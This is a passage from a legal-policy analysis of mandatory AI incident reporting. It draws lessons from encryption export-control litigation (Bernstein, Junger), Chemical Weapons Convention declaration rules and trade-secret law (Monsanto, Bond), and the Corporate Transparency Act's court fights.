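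The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Defense Production Act for longer, to September 30, 2031. The bill would also limit one of the act's strongest powers, making companies put government contracts first, to declared emergencies and disasters. That is close to the limit critics of the AI mandate wanted for the whole act. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

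## How encryption export controls moved from licences to notices

No company sued over the AI mandate, so its legal theory went untested. An older reporting rule from the same bureau, covering encryption software, did follow litigation. Until January 2000, Americans generally needed a government licence to post encryption software on the internet, and two professors sued over that requirement. The Commerce Department then replaced the licence for published code with an email notice. It kept the notice requirement for 21 years, then voluntarily dropped most of it.

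### What a researcher needed before publishing

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government listed encryption software as a munition, and the State Department controlled its export under the same regulations as weapons. A State Department official later told a court that the spread of encryption products would help foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications from American intelligence.

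Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought the line between controlled and uncontrolled software was absurd. The regulations covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show that a hash function could easily become an encryption system. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function itself, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one. Bernstein also wrote a mathematical paper and, later, instructions in English.

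Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his work on encryption. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), an opinion from the federal appeals court for the western states, officials replied that he needed a licence for the paper, the code and the instructions. They told him only in June 1995, after he had sued, that the paper had never needed one. The government criminally investigated another man for publishing encryption software online. In a third case, the department classed a floppy disk as a defense article although it held the same source code as a printed book.

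In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS. The new regulations still treated posting code online as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Printed code was exempt, but the bureau reserved the right to control pages that were easy to scan into a computer.

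Researchers needed a licence to post encryption code and had to show that the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Officials had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused could appeal within the department, which promised an answer "within a reasonable time", but they could not ask a court to review the final decision.

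### Why a licence to publish is a prior restraint

Bernstein argued that source code is speech. Programmers write it in languages such as C, which people can read, and another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Cryptographers use source code to explain a method precisely, much as economists use graphs. An expert witness illustrated this with an ancient recipe for square roots: guess, divide the number by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat. The recipe still explains the method when it is written as source code, provided the reader knows the programming language.

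The government barely disputed this, but replied that source code, unlike a recipe, can also make a computer carry out its instructions. It said the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to control encryption code "solely on the basis of what it does". The Ninth Circuit panel rejected that argument by two votes to one in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that source code must be translated before it can run, and that speech does not lose its protection because it also has a function. Otherwise, she reasoned, officials could require a licence for speaking once computers could obey spoken commands.

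The next step was to show that the licence was a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because an official who can refuse permission may silence critics without the public learning what they would have said, and applicants may censor themselves to stay in favor. Fletcher cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had reason to keep quiet about the export process because they depended on the people running it.

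Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a licensing system for speech can be constitutional if it has three strict safeguards: a short, fixed time limit for the decision, prompt review by a court, and a duty on the censor to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed the first two, and the panel did not need to consider the third. It also found that a test of "national security and foreign policy interests" put almost no limit on officials' discretion. The government did not claim that Snuffle fell within the narrow exception for publications that would directly and immediately endanger the country.

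Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He thought most people wanted encryption code to use rather than to read, and that the exemption for printed code showed the rules were not aimed at ideas. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work, so the judges disagreed mainly about whether Bernstein could challenge the rules as a whole.

The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. That limit would matter to an AI developer who relied on the case, because model weights, like object code, are numbers that nobody reads as text.

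### What the courts left standing

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without a licence, but he might need one for the electronic version. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional.

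The Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. Three judges unanimously held that the First Amendment protects source code, which they compared to a musical score that most people cannot read. But they said the code's function might justify regulating it. National security could outweigh free speech, they wrote, if officials proved that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. They did not decide whether the licence was a prior restraint. Commerce had changed its regulations in January, so they sent the case back to the district court to consider the new ones. No later ruling on the new regulations is known.

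On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew Fletcher's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999), so Bernstein's victory no longer stood as precedent. The government changed the rules before the rehearing could take place. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records that Bernstein amended his complaint in January 2002 to argue that the new rules were still a prior restraint. The district court dismissed the suit in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

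*Junger* is the surviving appellate precedent, and it protects source code but leaves room for regulation. The stronger holding, that requiring an open-ended licence to publish code is unconstitutional, survives only in the district court rulings that Bernstein won.

### The exchange of January 2000

The White House announced a new encryption export policy in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on January 14. Exporters' obligations now varied with the product and the buyer.

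| Export | Requirement from January 2000 |
|---|---|
| Published source code | Send the government its web address or a copy by the time of export |
| Retail products, to any buyer | Technical review first, then reports on some sales |
| Other products, to private buyers | Technical review first, then reports on some sales |
| Other products, to foreign governments | Licence |
| Any product, to a US company's foreign subsidiary | No review or report |

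These relaxations did not apply to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. An author could not knowingly send code to those countries, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as doing so.

For published code, the author sent one email when first posting it and copied an office at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters. Nobody reviewed the code beforehand, and people who later used it did not have to send a notice. The bureau estimated that the email would take five minutes. Because the email gave a web address for code that was already public, it contained no trade secrets and needed no confidentiality protection.

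The technical review was closer to a licence because officials could still block a sale. A company submitted its product's algorithms and key lengths, but it no longer needed explicit approval and could sell to private buyers after 30 days unless the bureau told it otherwise.

Sellers then had to report twice a year, by August 1 and February 1, on the quantities they had exported and the names and addresses of distributors and direct buyers. The bureau estimated that each report would take four hours. It exempted free downloads, retail sales to individual consumers and most banking uses, which spared small developers and kept ordinary customers' names out of government files. It expected its main collection of encryption paperwork to take companies a total of 692 hours a year, about a seventh of what it later estimated for the AI mandate.

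The rule was carefully scoped, but its legal basis was comparatively weak. The Export Administration Act had expired in August 1994, and presidents had kept its regulations in force by declaring an emergency under IEEPA and renewing it every year. The Supreme Court later held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The bureau also skipped notice and comment, relying on an exemption for military and foreign affairs, although it invited comments after the rule took effect. Congress fixed the statutory basis in 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act. That act authorizes export regulations directly and still lets BIS issue them without notice and comment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

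### Two decades of smaller duties

None of these duties had an expiry date, but officials kept revisiting them. In October 2000 the bureau ended sales reports for retail operating systems and desktop programs such as browsers and word processors. The final rule also let people export free object code on the same terms as the published source code behind it (Federal Register, 2000). In 2002 the government let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits without a licence, after a 30-day review (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2002).

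In June 2010, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* made a larger change by abolishing the 30-day wait for most mass-market and other less sensitive products. Companies now registered once and then submitted a list each February of the products they had classified themselves and exported the year before. For less sensitive products, this annual list replaced twice-yearly sales reports, so the government no longer learned who the buyers were. The bureau kept the wait for some sensitive products, including certain tools for investigating network breaches. It dropped the registration step in 2016.

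In March 2021 BIS stopped requiring email notifications for most published source code and annual reports for most mass-market products. It expected email notifications to fall by 80 percent, according to JD Supra. The law firm Goodwin (2021) called the end of the source-code notification "a subtle but important win for free speech". Jones Day's *Commerce Reduces Requirements Relating to Mass-Market Encryption Items and Publicly Available Software* (2021) explains that makers of some mass-market components, including encryption chips, still had to file classification requests or reports.

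Today the duty to report published code applies only to "non-standard cryptography". The law firm Wiley's *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* describes this as generally meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has adopted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* requires the author to email the code's web address or a copy of the code to BIS and the Fort Meade office. An author who sent an address must send the new one if the code moves, and one who sent a copy must send another whenever the encryption changes. Bernstein might avoid this duty if he published his mathematical paper before his code, because Snuffle's method would no longer be unpublished.

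Companies selling more sensitive products still file classification requests and sales reports. Some exports, particularly to foreign governments, still need a licence.

### Objections the notice removed and those it left

Replacing the licence with a notice removed the features that had made the licence so easy to attack. Officials no longer judged whether publishing a piece of code served the national interest, so they had no discretion to abuse. Authors did not have to wait for a decision, so the lack of deadlines and court review mattered far less. Researchers who criticized the policy also had little to fear, because the office could not refuse their next paper.

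Bernstein still objected that publishing without the email was illegal. A duty to notify by the time of publication is a condition on speech, even if anyone can meet it in five minutes. It also ends anonymity, because the author must email the government and copy an intelligence agency. Fletcher had suggested in her opinion that encryption controls might affect the right to speak anonymously, but no court settled that question or decided whether the notice was compelled speech. Developers can also raise the compelled-speech objection against state AI laws.

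Civil-liberties groups had supported both professors. The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* called the *Junger* decision a victory for privacy and intellectual freedom. The AAUP, an association of American professors, acknowledged that the government had eased its restrictions but said "the academic freedom concerns remain".

The government never conceded the constitutional argument. In the 2000 rule, officials said they controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any ideas it conveyed, and nearly the same sentence is in the regulations today. BIS could try to restore the licence requirement without notice and comment. The broader export control system still lets Commerce restrict software quickly and with little court review, as it did in 2026 with two Anthropic models. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and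 DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the models' release from those controls.

### Whether the form of the rule mattered

A skeptic could say that the lawyers deserve little credit. On this view, strong encryption had already spread around the world, American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, and the government gave in to industry pressure. The skeptic would add that the government would have eased the controls whatever the courts said, and that requiring an email rather than some other formality was a minor detail.

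Much of the record supports this. IBM, Microsoft, Sun Microsystems, Hewlett-Packard and Citigroup all commented on the January 2000 rule. The Federal Register summary of the comments lists demands to match any European relaxation and to reduce or eliminate reporting. The October rule followed a European one, and the bureau said it wanted to ensure American companies "are not disadvantaged". Most of the commercial benefit went to finished products, which companies usually sell as object code, and the Bernstein panel had expressly declined to address object code. The cuts of 2010 came long after both lawsuits had become inactive, and BIS justified them partly by the competitiveness of American products.

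The lawsuits may partly explain the change in the rules for published code. Commerce had long exempted other software that foreigners could already get elsewhere but had refused to exempt encryption, so wide availability had not previously been enough to change its policy. Fletcher's opinion came out in May 1999. That month, a lawyer predicted in FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) that the ruling would force the administration and Congress to rethink their whole approach if it survived, which he called "a huge 'if'". The White House announced its new policy four months later, while the case was still open. Published source code, the subject of both lawsuits, then got the lightest treatment of any product on general sale or release, with no review.

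That pattern doesn't prove that the courts caused the change. The bureau said the special treatment was partly a response to open-source software development, and code that anyone can copy is the hardest kind to control. A government that had simply given up on stopping the spread of encryption might also have freed published code first. Market pressure probably explains most of the easing, while the litigation probably added urgency and may have determined how officials treated source code.

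The form of the rule better explains what happened afterwards. The NSA was still interested in encryption in 2000. It gave up its say over what researchers published, but it still received the web addresses of their published code and technical details from companies, so it could keep track of the encryption in circulation. Industry wanted less reporting and got it in stages without going to court. Bernstein kept suing, but he could no longer show that officials had blocked a publication, and the judge dismissed his case. His case would have been much stronger if Commerce had still required a licence for published code, even one it granted quickly and generously.

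## Chemical weapons declarations and the protection of trade secrets

The encryption notice of 2000 concerned code that was already public. Chemical companies have more to lose from reporting. A 1998 federal law requires many of them to declare what they make and roughly how much. Congress passed it to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in 1993. The government sends some of the declared information to an international organization, whose inspectors may then visit the plant.

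In the 1997 Senate debate, opponents predicted warrantless searches, leaked secrets and heavy burdens on small firms. Congress addressed all three objections in the 1998 act. No known court ruling has struck down the declaration requirements, and they have no expiry date, unlike the federal security rules for chemical plants, which lapsed in 2023.

### Why ordinary factories declare chemicals

The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. To enforce that ban, governments have to monitor industry as well as arsenals, because many of the ingredients are dual-use. Manufacturers put thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. Member countries therefore collect declarations from their own industries and send data to the Organisation for the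 Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to UK government guidance (2016), OPCW inspectors visit plants essentially to check that the declarations are accurate and the work is consistent with the treaty.

The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, based roughly on how widely industry uses them and how relevant they are to chemical warfare. A fourth tier covers other "discrete organic chemicals", a huge class of carbon compounds that includes acetone. These are the annual quantities in the American rules:

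| Tier | Examples | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams in total | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2 | PFIB, a toxic gas; Amiton, a nerve agent | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol and other precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
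| Other discrete organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in total |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency behind the AI mandate, collects the American declarations. Companies do not need its approval to make chemicals in the lower tiers. BIS regulates Schedule 1 chemicals more strictly. It forbids companies to make them for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and requires 45 days' notice before anyone imports them.

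The fourth tier covers factories that may never have handled a dangerous substance. According to the UK guidance, they are included because of their "versatile production capabilities". Equipment that makes one organic chemical can often make another. To keep this tier manageable, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals (UDOCs)* exempts polymers, refined oil products, food ingredients and plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives.

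Suppose a plant makes 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, and 40 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical, every year. It does not have to declare the thiodiglycol because it makes less than a tonne. It must declare the phosphorus trichloride because it makes more than 30 tonnes, but it will not receive routine inspections because it makes less than 200 tonnes.

Suppose the plant also makes a mixture containing another 300 kilograms of thiodiglycol. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals*, the company counts the thiodiglycol in a mixture only if its concentration is at least 30 percent. At 32 percent, the plant's total rises from 800 to 1,100 kilograms and the company must declare it, but at 25 percent the total stays at 800 kilograms and no declaration is required.

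### The Senate fight of 1997

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) said these conditions covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern". In the previous Congress, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had recommended approval subject to 7 conditions and 11 declarations in *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, but the full Senate did not vote on the treaty.

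The inspections drew much of the criticism. *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, predicted that voters' anger would grow once inspectors demanded "an exhaustive look at their plants, their products, and their files and databases". It argued that the inspections undermined the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Opponents also feared that an inspector could pass a company's secrets to a foreign competitor and then claim immunity from American lawsuits. Small firms would have to prepare for inspections without the legal and technical staff of a large manufacturer.

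The industry's main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, nevertheless supported ratification. Its members had a commercial motive, because the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. BIS's regulations now generally prohibit trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with those countries. If the United States had not joined, American exporters would have faced that barrier in every country that joined. The association's support made it harder for opponents to speak for business as a whole, though it is weaker evidence of the smallest firms' views, since they had fewer exports to protect.

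Several of the conditions set by the U.S. Senate (1997) dealt with these objections:

- Condition 9 requires the President to certify every year that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are not significantly harming legitimate chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms.
- Condition 16 applies when an OPCW employee willfully leaks an American company's secrets and causes a loss. If the organization does not lift the employee's immunity within 270 days of the President's notice to Congress, the United States must withhold half of its annual dues until it does or the company is satisfied.
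- Condition 18 keeps samples collected in the United States out of foreign laboratories.
- Condition 28 requires a warrant for any inspection to which the owner does not consent.

The Heritage Foundation credited the warrant condition to two Republican senators, Trent Lott and Jesse Helms, and acknowledged that the treaty's original inspection provisions did not include it. The foundation still opposed the treaty. The critics lost the vote but got many of the safeguards they wanted, and a later administration could not drop those safeguards as easily as an informal promise.

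### How the 1998 act answered the critics

In the implementing act, the U.S. Congress turned the Senate's conditions into detailed procedures. An owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant. A routine visit requires an administrative warrant, supported by an affidavit showing, among other things, that the site has to report and that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures. A challenge inspection, which another member country can request at any site, requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. These warrants cover entry to the site, not the declarations. The question of whether a required report can itself be an unreasonable search arose later, with the Corporate Transparency Act.

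The act also limits how often inspectors can visit and what they can see. A judge may not authorize a third routine inspection of the same Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or other organic chemical site in a calendar year. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites, a judge also may not authorize a visit that would bring the national total above 20. Inspectors may not examine prices, personnel files or research data unless the treaty requires it. An FBI agent accompanies each team, but employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace-safety agency may not, so companies need not fear that a weapons inspection will also be used to check for pollution.

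To protect trade secrets, Congress exempted confidential business information from FOIA and made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for officials to leak it willfully. The same confidentiality rules cover OPCW staff. Before releasing protected information in the national interest, an agency must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hear its objections.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also reduces the amount of confidential information that could leak. Under its *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals*, a plant declares a production range, such as 30 to 200 tonnes, instead of an exact figure. BIS adds up companies' Schedule 3 trade figures before sending national totals to the OPCW. If a company files a declaration that wasn't required, BIS returns it and keeps no copy.

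A company that loses a trade secret can sue the United States for compensation, even if a foreign inspector was responsible. It must first present enough evidence that an inspector or OPCW official took or divulged the information without authorization. The government must then disprove the claim and cannot plead sovereign immunity, which normally shields it from suits. The company must give a year's notice before filing in the Court of Federal Claims, leaving diplomats time to seek redress. Inspectors whose actions cost the government money face sanctions for at least ten years.

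Congress offered small firms free help from the Defense Department in preparing for inspections. It also told agencies to collect only the minimum information the OPCW needs and to avoid asking for the same data twice. A company that willfully fails to report can still face a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation.

These protections have one large gap. The act sets no general limit on how the government uses the information it collects, and it requires the government to share information with other federal agencies to enforce "this Act or any other law". EPA staff cannot accompany inspectors onto the site, but they may receive the company's declaration if it bears on a pollution case. Confidentiality keeps a report from competitors but not from other regulators. An AI developer reporting the theft of a model would want to know whether the report could reach the officials who enforce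 privacy or consumer law.

Congress also wanted evidence of whether the critics had been right. The act requires the President to report every year on which companies file declarations, how many inspections take place and what they cost those companies. The reports must also describe possible industrial espionage and identify anyone claiming to have lost trade secrets. Few reporting rules test their opponents' predictions so directly, and an AI law could easily include the same requirement. The rule's survival is weaker evidence that the critics were wrong, since a company that lost a secret might prefer not to disclose it.

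The declaration requirements have lasted politically. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) finalized interim rules dating from December 1999. The final rules were still in force in April 2026, after four changes of president.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when that protection covers a trade secret. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides, which it could not sell without registering them with the EPA. In 1978, Congress allowed the agency to disclose much of this data and, after a period of exclusive use, to consider it when reviewing competitors' applications. Monsanto sued to stop both practices.

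The Court held that a trade secret counts as property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats it as property. Much of a secret's value comes from keeping it from others, so disclosure destroys the owner's competitive advantage even if the data remain useful. Whether the government owed Monsanto anything depended on what protection the law provided when the company submitted each set of data.

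| Date of submission | What the law promised | Whether disclosure would be a taking |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | Only the limited secrecy set out in the new law | No |

A general law against leaks by federal employees already existed before 1972, but the Court did not treat it as a promise of secrecy, so Monsanto needed an explicit guarantee. A legislature that breaks such a guarantee may have to pay compensation, but it has a much stronger defense if it warned companies about disclosure in advance.

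Even a successful takings claim may leave a reporting rule in force. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed an order blocking the pesticide provisions because Monsanto could seek compensation under another statute. The government therefore often risks having to pay compensation rather than having its rule blocked.

The decision gives less support to rules that offer companies nothing in return. The Court called Monsanto's submissions voluntary because the company received permission to sell pesticides. Larkfield, the developer whose model was stolen, would have to report the theft without receiving permission or any other benefit. If the law made it publish details of its security or training methods, its lawyers could argue that this was a taking despite the advance warning. The government would reply that companies in a regulated industry must expect some disclosure. Keeping trade secrets out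 of public reports avoids most of this dispute.

When a law promises to keep reports confidential, the exceptions matter as much as the promise. Under the 1998 act, companies know in advance that their information may go to the OPCW, congressional committees and other agencies, so they would find it hard to claim under *Monsanto* that they had expected otherwise. A drafter who wants officials to share AI incident reports with allied governments, for example, should write that into the statute before the first company files a report.

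### Bond and the kitchen cupboard

The declaration rules apply to listed chemicals or defined classes above set quantities. The criminal ban in the same act is much broader. It prohibits people from possessing or using any toxic chemical, defined as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, except for peaceful or other permitted purposes.

Federal prosecutors applied this ban to Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. Bond had learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another chemical on Amazon, and spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. She hoped to give Haynes a rash. Haynes suffered one minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with two counts of possessing and using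 a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out Bond's chemical weapons convictions. All nine justices agreed on the result, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*, but Justice Antonin Scalia and others did not join the majority's reasoning. Bond had argued that Congress could not use a treaty to take over the states' power to punish local crime. The majority avoided that constitutional question by reading the chemical weapons statute narrowly. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that states normally prosecute assaults, so courts need a clear indication from Congress before they conclude that a federal law covers them.

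The act's broad definition did not provide that indication. On the government's reading, Roberts wrote, the ban would cover the detergent under the kitchen sink, and a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of a serious federal crime. He saw no sign that Congress had wanted a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime". Prosecutors could still use the ban against terrorists and people who stockpile deadly poisons, the targets of most of the few earlier prosecutions.

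*Bond* shows that a statutory basis may not be enough to defeat a charge of overreach. Congress had passed the act, the treaty supported it and its literal wording covered Bond's conduct, but she still won. The ruling did not affect the declaration requirements, and a challenger would struggle to use it against them, because a list of chemicals and tonnages gives a court the clear indication of what the law covers that the criminal ban lacked.

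The federalism argument would be weaker against a national AI reporting rule, because supervising large technology companies is not traditionally a local police matter. But the drafting problem would be similar. A duty to report on any software "capable of causing serious harm" would cover programs that control traffic lights and water pumps. A court might narrow the phrase years later, but until then companies would have to guess its meaning.

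### Tonnes, computation and spending

Chemical declaration thresholds depend on both the substance and its amount. A plant must declare BZ above one kilogram but phosgene only above 30 tonnes. The main AI threshold in BIS's 2024 draft, 10²⁶ operations, was based only on the amount of computation used in training. Its nearest chemical equivalent is the tier for other organic chemicals, which covers plants because of what they could make. President Biden's order came closer to the schedules of listed chemicals by setting a lower threshold for biological models.

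Quantity is a better measure of danger for chemicals than computation is for AI. A tonne of thiodiglycol can make the same amount of mustard gas today as it could in 1997. But AI developers keep finding ways to get a more capable model from the same computation, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more of the kind of models its drafters were worried about.

Stealing model weights also differs from stealing chemicals. A thief who takes one percent of a plant's thiodiglycol has one percent of the potential weapon, and inspectors can look for the loss by comparing what the plant made with what it used and sold. Copying Larkfield's weights gives the thief the whole model and removes nothing from the company's computers.

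Both kinds of threshold give companies a reason to stay just below them. BIS applies the Schedule 2 quantities to each plant, so two plants on one site could each make 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol without having to declare it. An AI developer could try to split its training into several runs or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. A law can count related training runs together, but this makes the threshold harder to apply.

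Spending is a less direct measure of danger. The cost of training the same model changes with the price of chips and electricity, and a careful company may spend more on safety tests than a reckless one. Spending and revenue are more useful for deciding which companies can afford to report.

Someone has to be able to change a threshold, whatever it measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) lowered the concentration at which companies must count the more dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals in a mixture. The threshold is now 10 percent, the lowest the 1998 act allows, so BIS could tighten the rule without new legislation but could not extend it to trace amounts. When someone proposes adding a chemical to the schedules, the Senate's Condition 23 requires the President to report to the Foreign Relations Committee on the likely effect on American industry. An AI law could similarly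 let an agency lower the computation threshold to a limit set by Congress, after reporting how many more companies would have to comply.

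## The Corporate Transparency Act and the problem of breadth

The chemical weapons rules apply to plants that handle large amounts of certain substances, but the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 applied to nearly every small company in the United States. It required them to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them, so that investigators could trace money through shell companies, which have few or no employees, customers or assets. Congress had explicitly authorized these reports, which it never did for the AI mandate of 2023, and the only federal appeals court to rule on the act has upheld it. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted more than 99.9 percent of the companies, before a deadline had taken effect for most of them.

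### Who had to report

Most states let people form a company without naming its owners. Criminals exploited this by setting up chains of companies that owned one another, so an investigator who obtained one company's ownership records might learn only the name of the next.

The act covered corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities created by filing papers with a state, as well as foreign companies registered to do business in one. Each had to name its "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it or exercised "substantial control" over it. New companies also had to name the person who filed the papers. Companies had to report each person's name, birth date, address and identity-document number to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's criminal-enforcement bureau, and had 30 days to report a change.

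The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) counts 24 exemptions from the Corporate Transparency Act, including those for banks, insurers and any company with more than 20 employees, more than $5 million in revenue and an office in the United States. The act exempted large companies because shell companies, its target, are small almost by definition. AI laws usually exempt small firms instead. FinCEN estimated that 32.6 million existing companies would have to report, along with 5 million new ones every year from 2025 to 2034.

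Anyone who willfully failed to report faced up to two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and a civil penalty of $500 a day, which inflation had raised to $591 according to Reason. Leaking a report carried heavier penalties of up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. FinCEN kept the database private and could share reports only with certain kinds of agencies, sometimes only with a court's permission. These protections were strong, but they did little for owners who mainly objected to giving law enforcement the information at all.

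The act had supporters in both parties. Congress passed it as part of the annual defense bill, overriding President Trump's veto with the required two-thirds vote in each chamber. Police associations and financial firms had backed it at a hearing in 2019. Opponents thought Congress had not scrutinized the act properly because it was part of the defense bill. Burton (2024), in *Why Small Businesses Cheer as Judge Strikes Down 'Transparency' Law*, complained that lawmakers "snuck" it into 1,480 pages of other legislation. The vote is weaker evidence of support than a vote on the act alone would have been, since few members will reject a defense budget over 21 pages about company ownership.

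### Whether forming a company is commerce

The National Small Business Association and one of its members, Isaac Winkles, sued in November 2022, six weeks after FinCEN issued its reporting rule. Winkles co-owned two property companies in Alabama. Unlike the advocacy groups that opposed the AI mandate, he had to report, so he could sue. The government argued that he had already given similar details on tax returns and passport forms. Judge Liles Burke answered that the injury was having to give those details to a criminal-enforcement bureau.

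Congress can pass a law only under a power the Constitution grants it. The government relied mainly on the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has held that this power covers three things: the channels of commerce, such as highways and telephone networks; the vehicles, people and goods that move through them; and activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. On March 1, 2024, Burke ruled that the act regulated none of these.

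Burke reasoned that the duty to report began when a state accepted a company's papers, whether or not the company ever bought or sold anything. The government conceded that filing papers was not by itself enough to invoke the commerce power, and relied instead on what companies do afterwards. Burke replied that Congress may not regulate people merely because they are likely to engage in commerce later, a principle he took from the Supreme Court's 2012 decision on compulsory health insurance. He also rejected arguments based on taxation, foreign affairs and national security.

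Burke thought Congress could easily have avoided the problem by imposing the same duty on companies "as soon as they engaged in commerce". His order protected only the plaintiffs, including an association with more than 65,000 member businesses. Those businesses made up about 0.2 percent of the companies FinCEN expected to report, so nearly all companies covered by the law still had to report.

### The injunctions and the moving deadline

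Companies that existed before 2024 had until January 1, 2025, to file. In early December 2024, a federal judge in Texas found the act probably unconstitutional and blocked it nationwide, in a suit by the firearms retailer Texas Top Cop Shop and other plaintiffs. Judges in Oregon and Virginia had reached the opposite conclusion that autumn.

The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On December 23, one panel of judges found that the government had made a "strong showing" that it would win, according to Law360's *Texas Top Cop Shop v. McHenry*. The panel suspended the injunction, which revived the January 1 deadline. *Whiplash* (Casady, 2024) reports that three judges who did not give their names restored the injunction three days later to preserve the status quo until the court had heard the full appeal.

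| Date | What happened | Did existing companies have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2024 | Texas judge blocks the act nationwide | No |
| December 23 | Fifth Circuit judges suspend the block | Yes, with the January 1 deadline back in force |
| December 26 | Other Fifth Circuit judges restore the block | No |
| January 7, 2025 | Second Texas judge blocks the reporting rule | No |
| January 23 | Supreme Court suspends the first block | No, because the second still applied |
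| Mid-February | Second Texas judge suspends his own order | Yes, by March 21 |
| March 2 | Treasury stops enforcing the rule against US companies | In theory |
| March 26 | Treasury exempts US companies | No |

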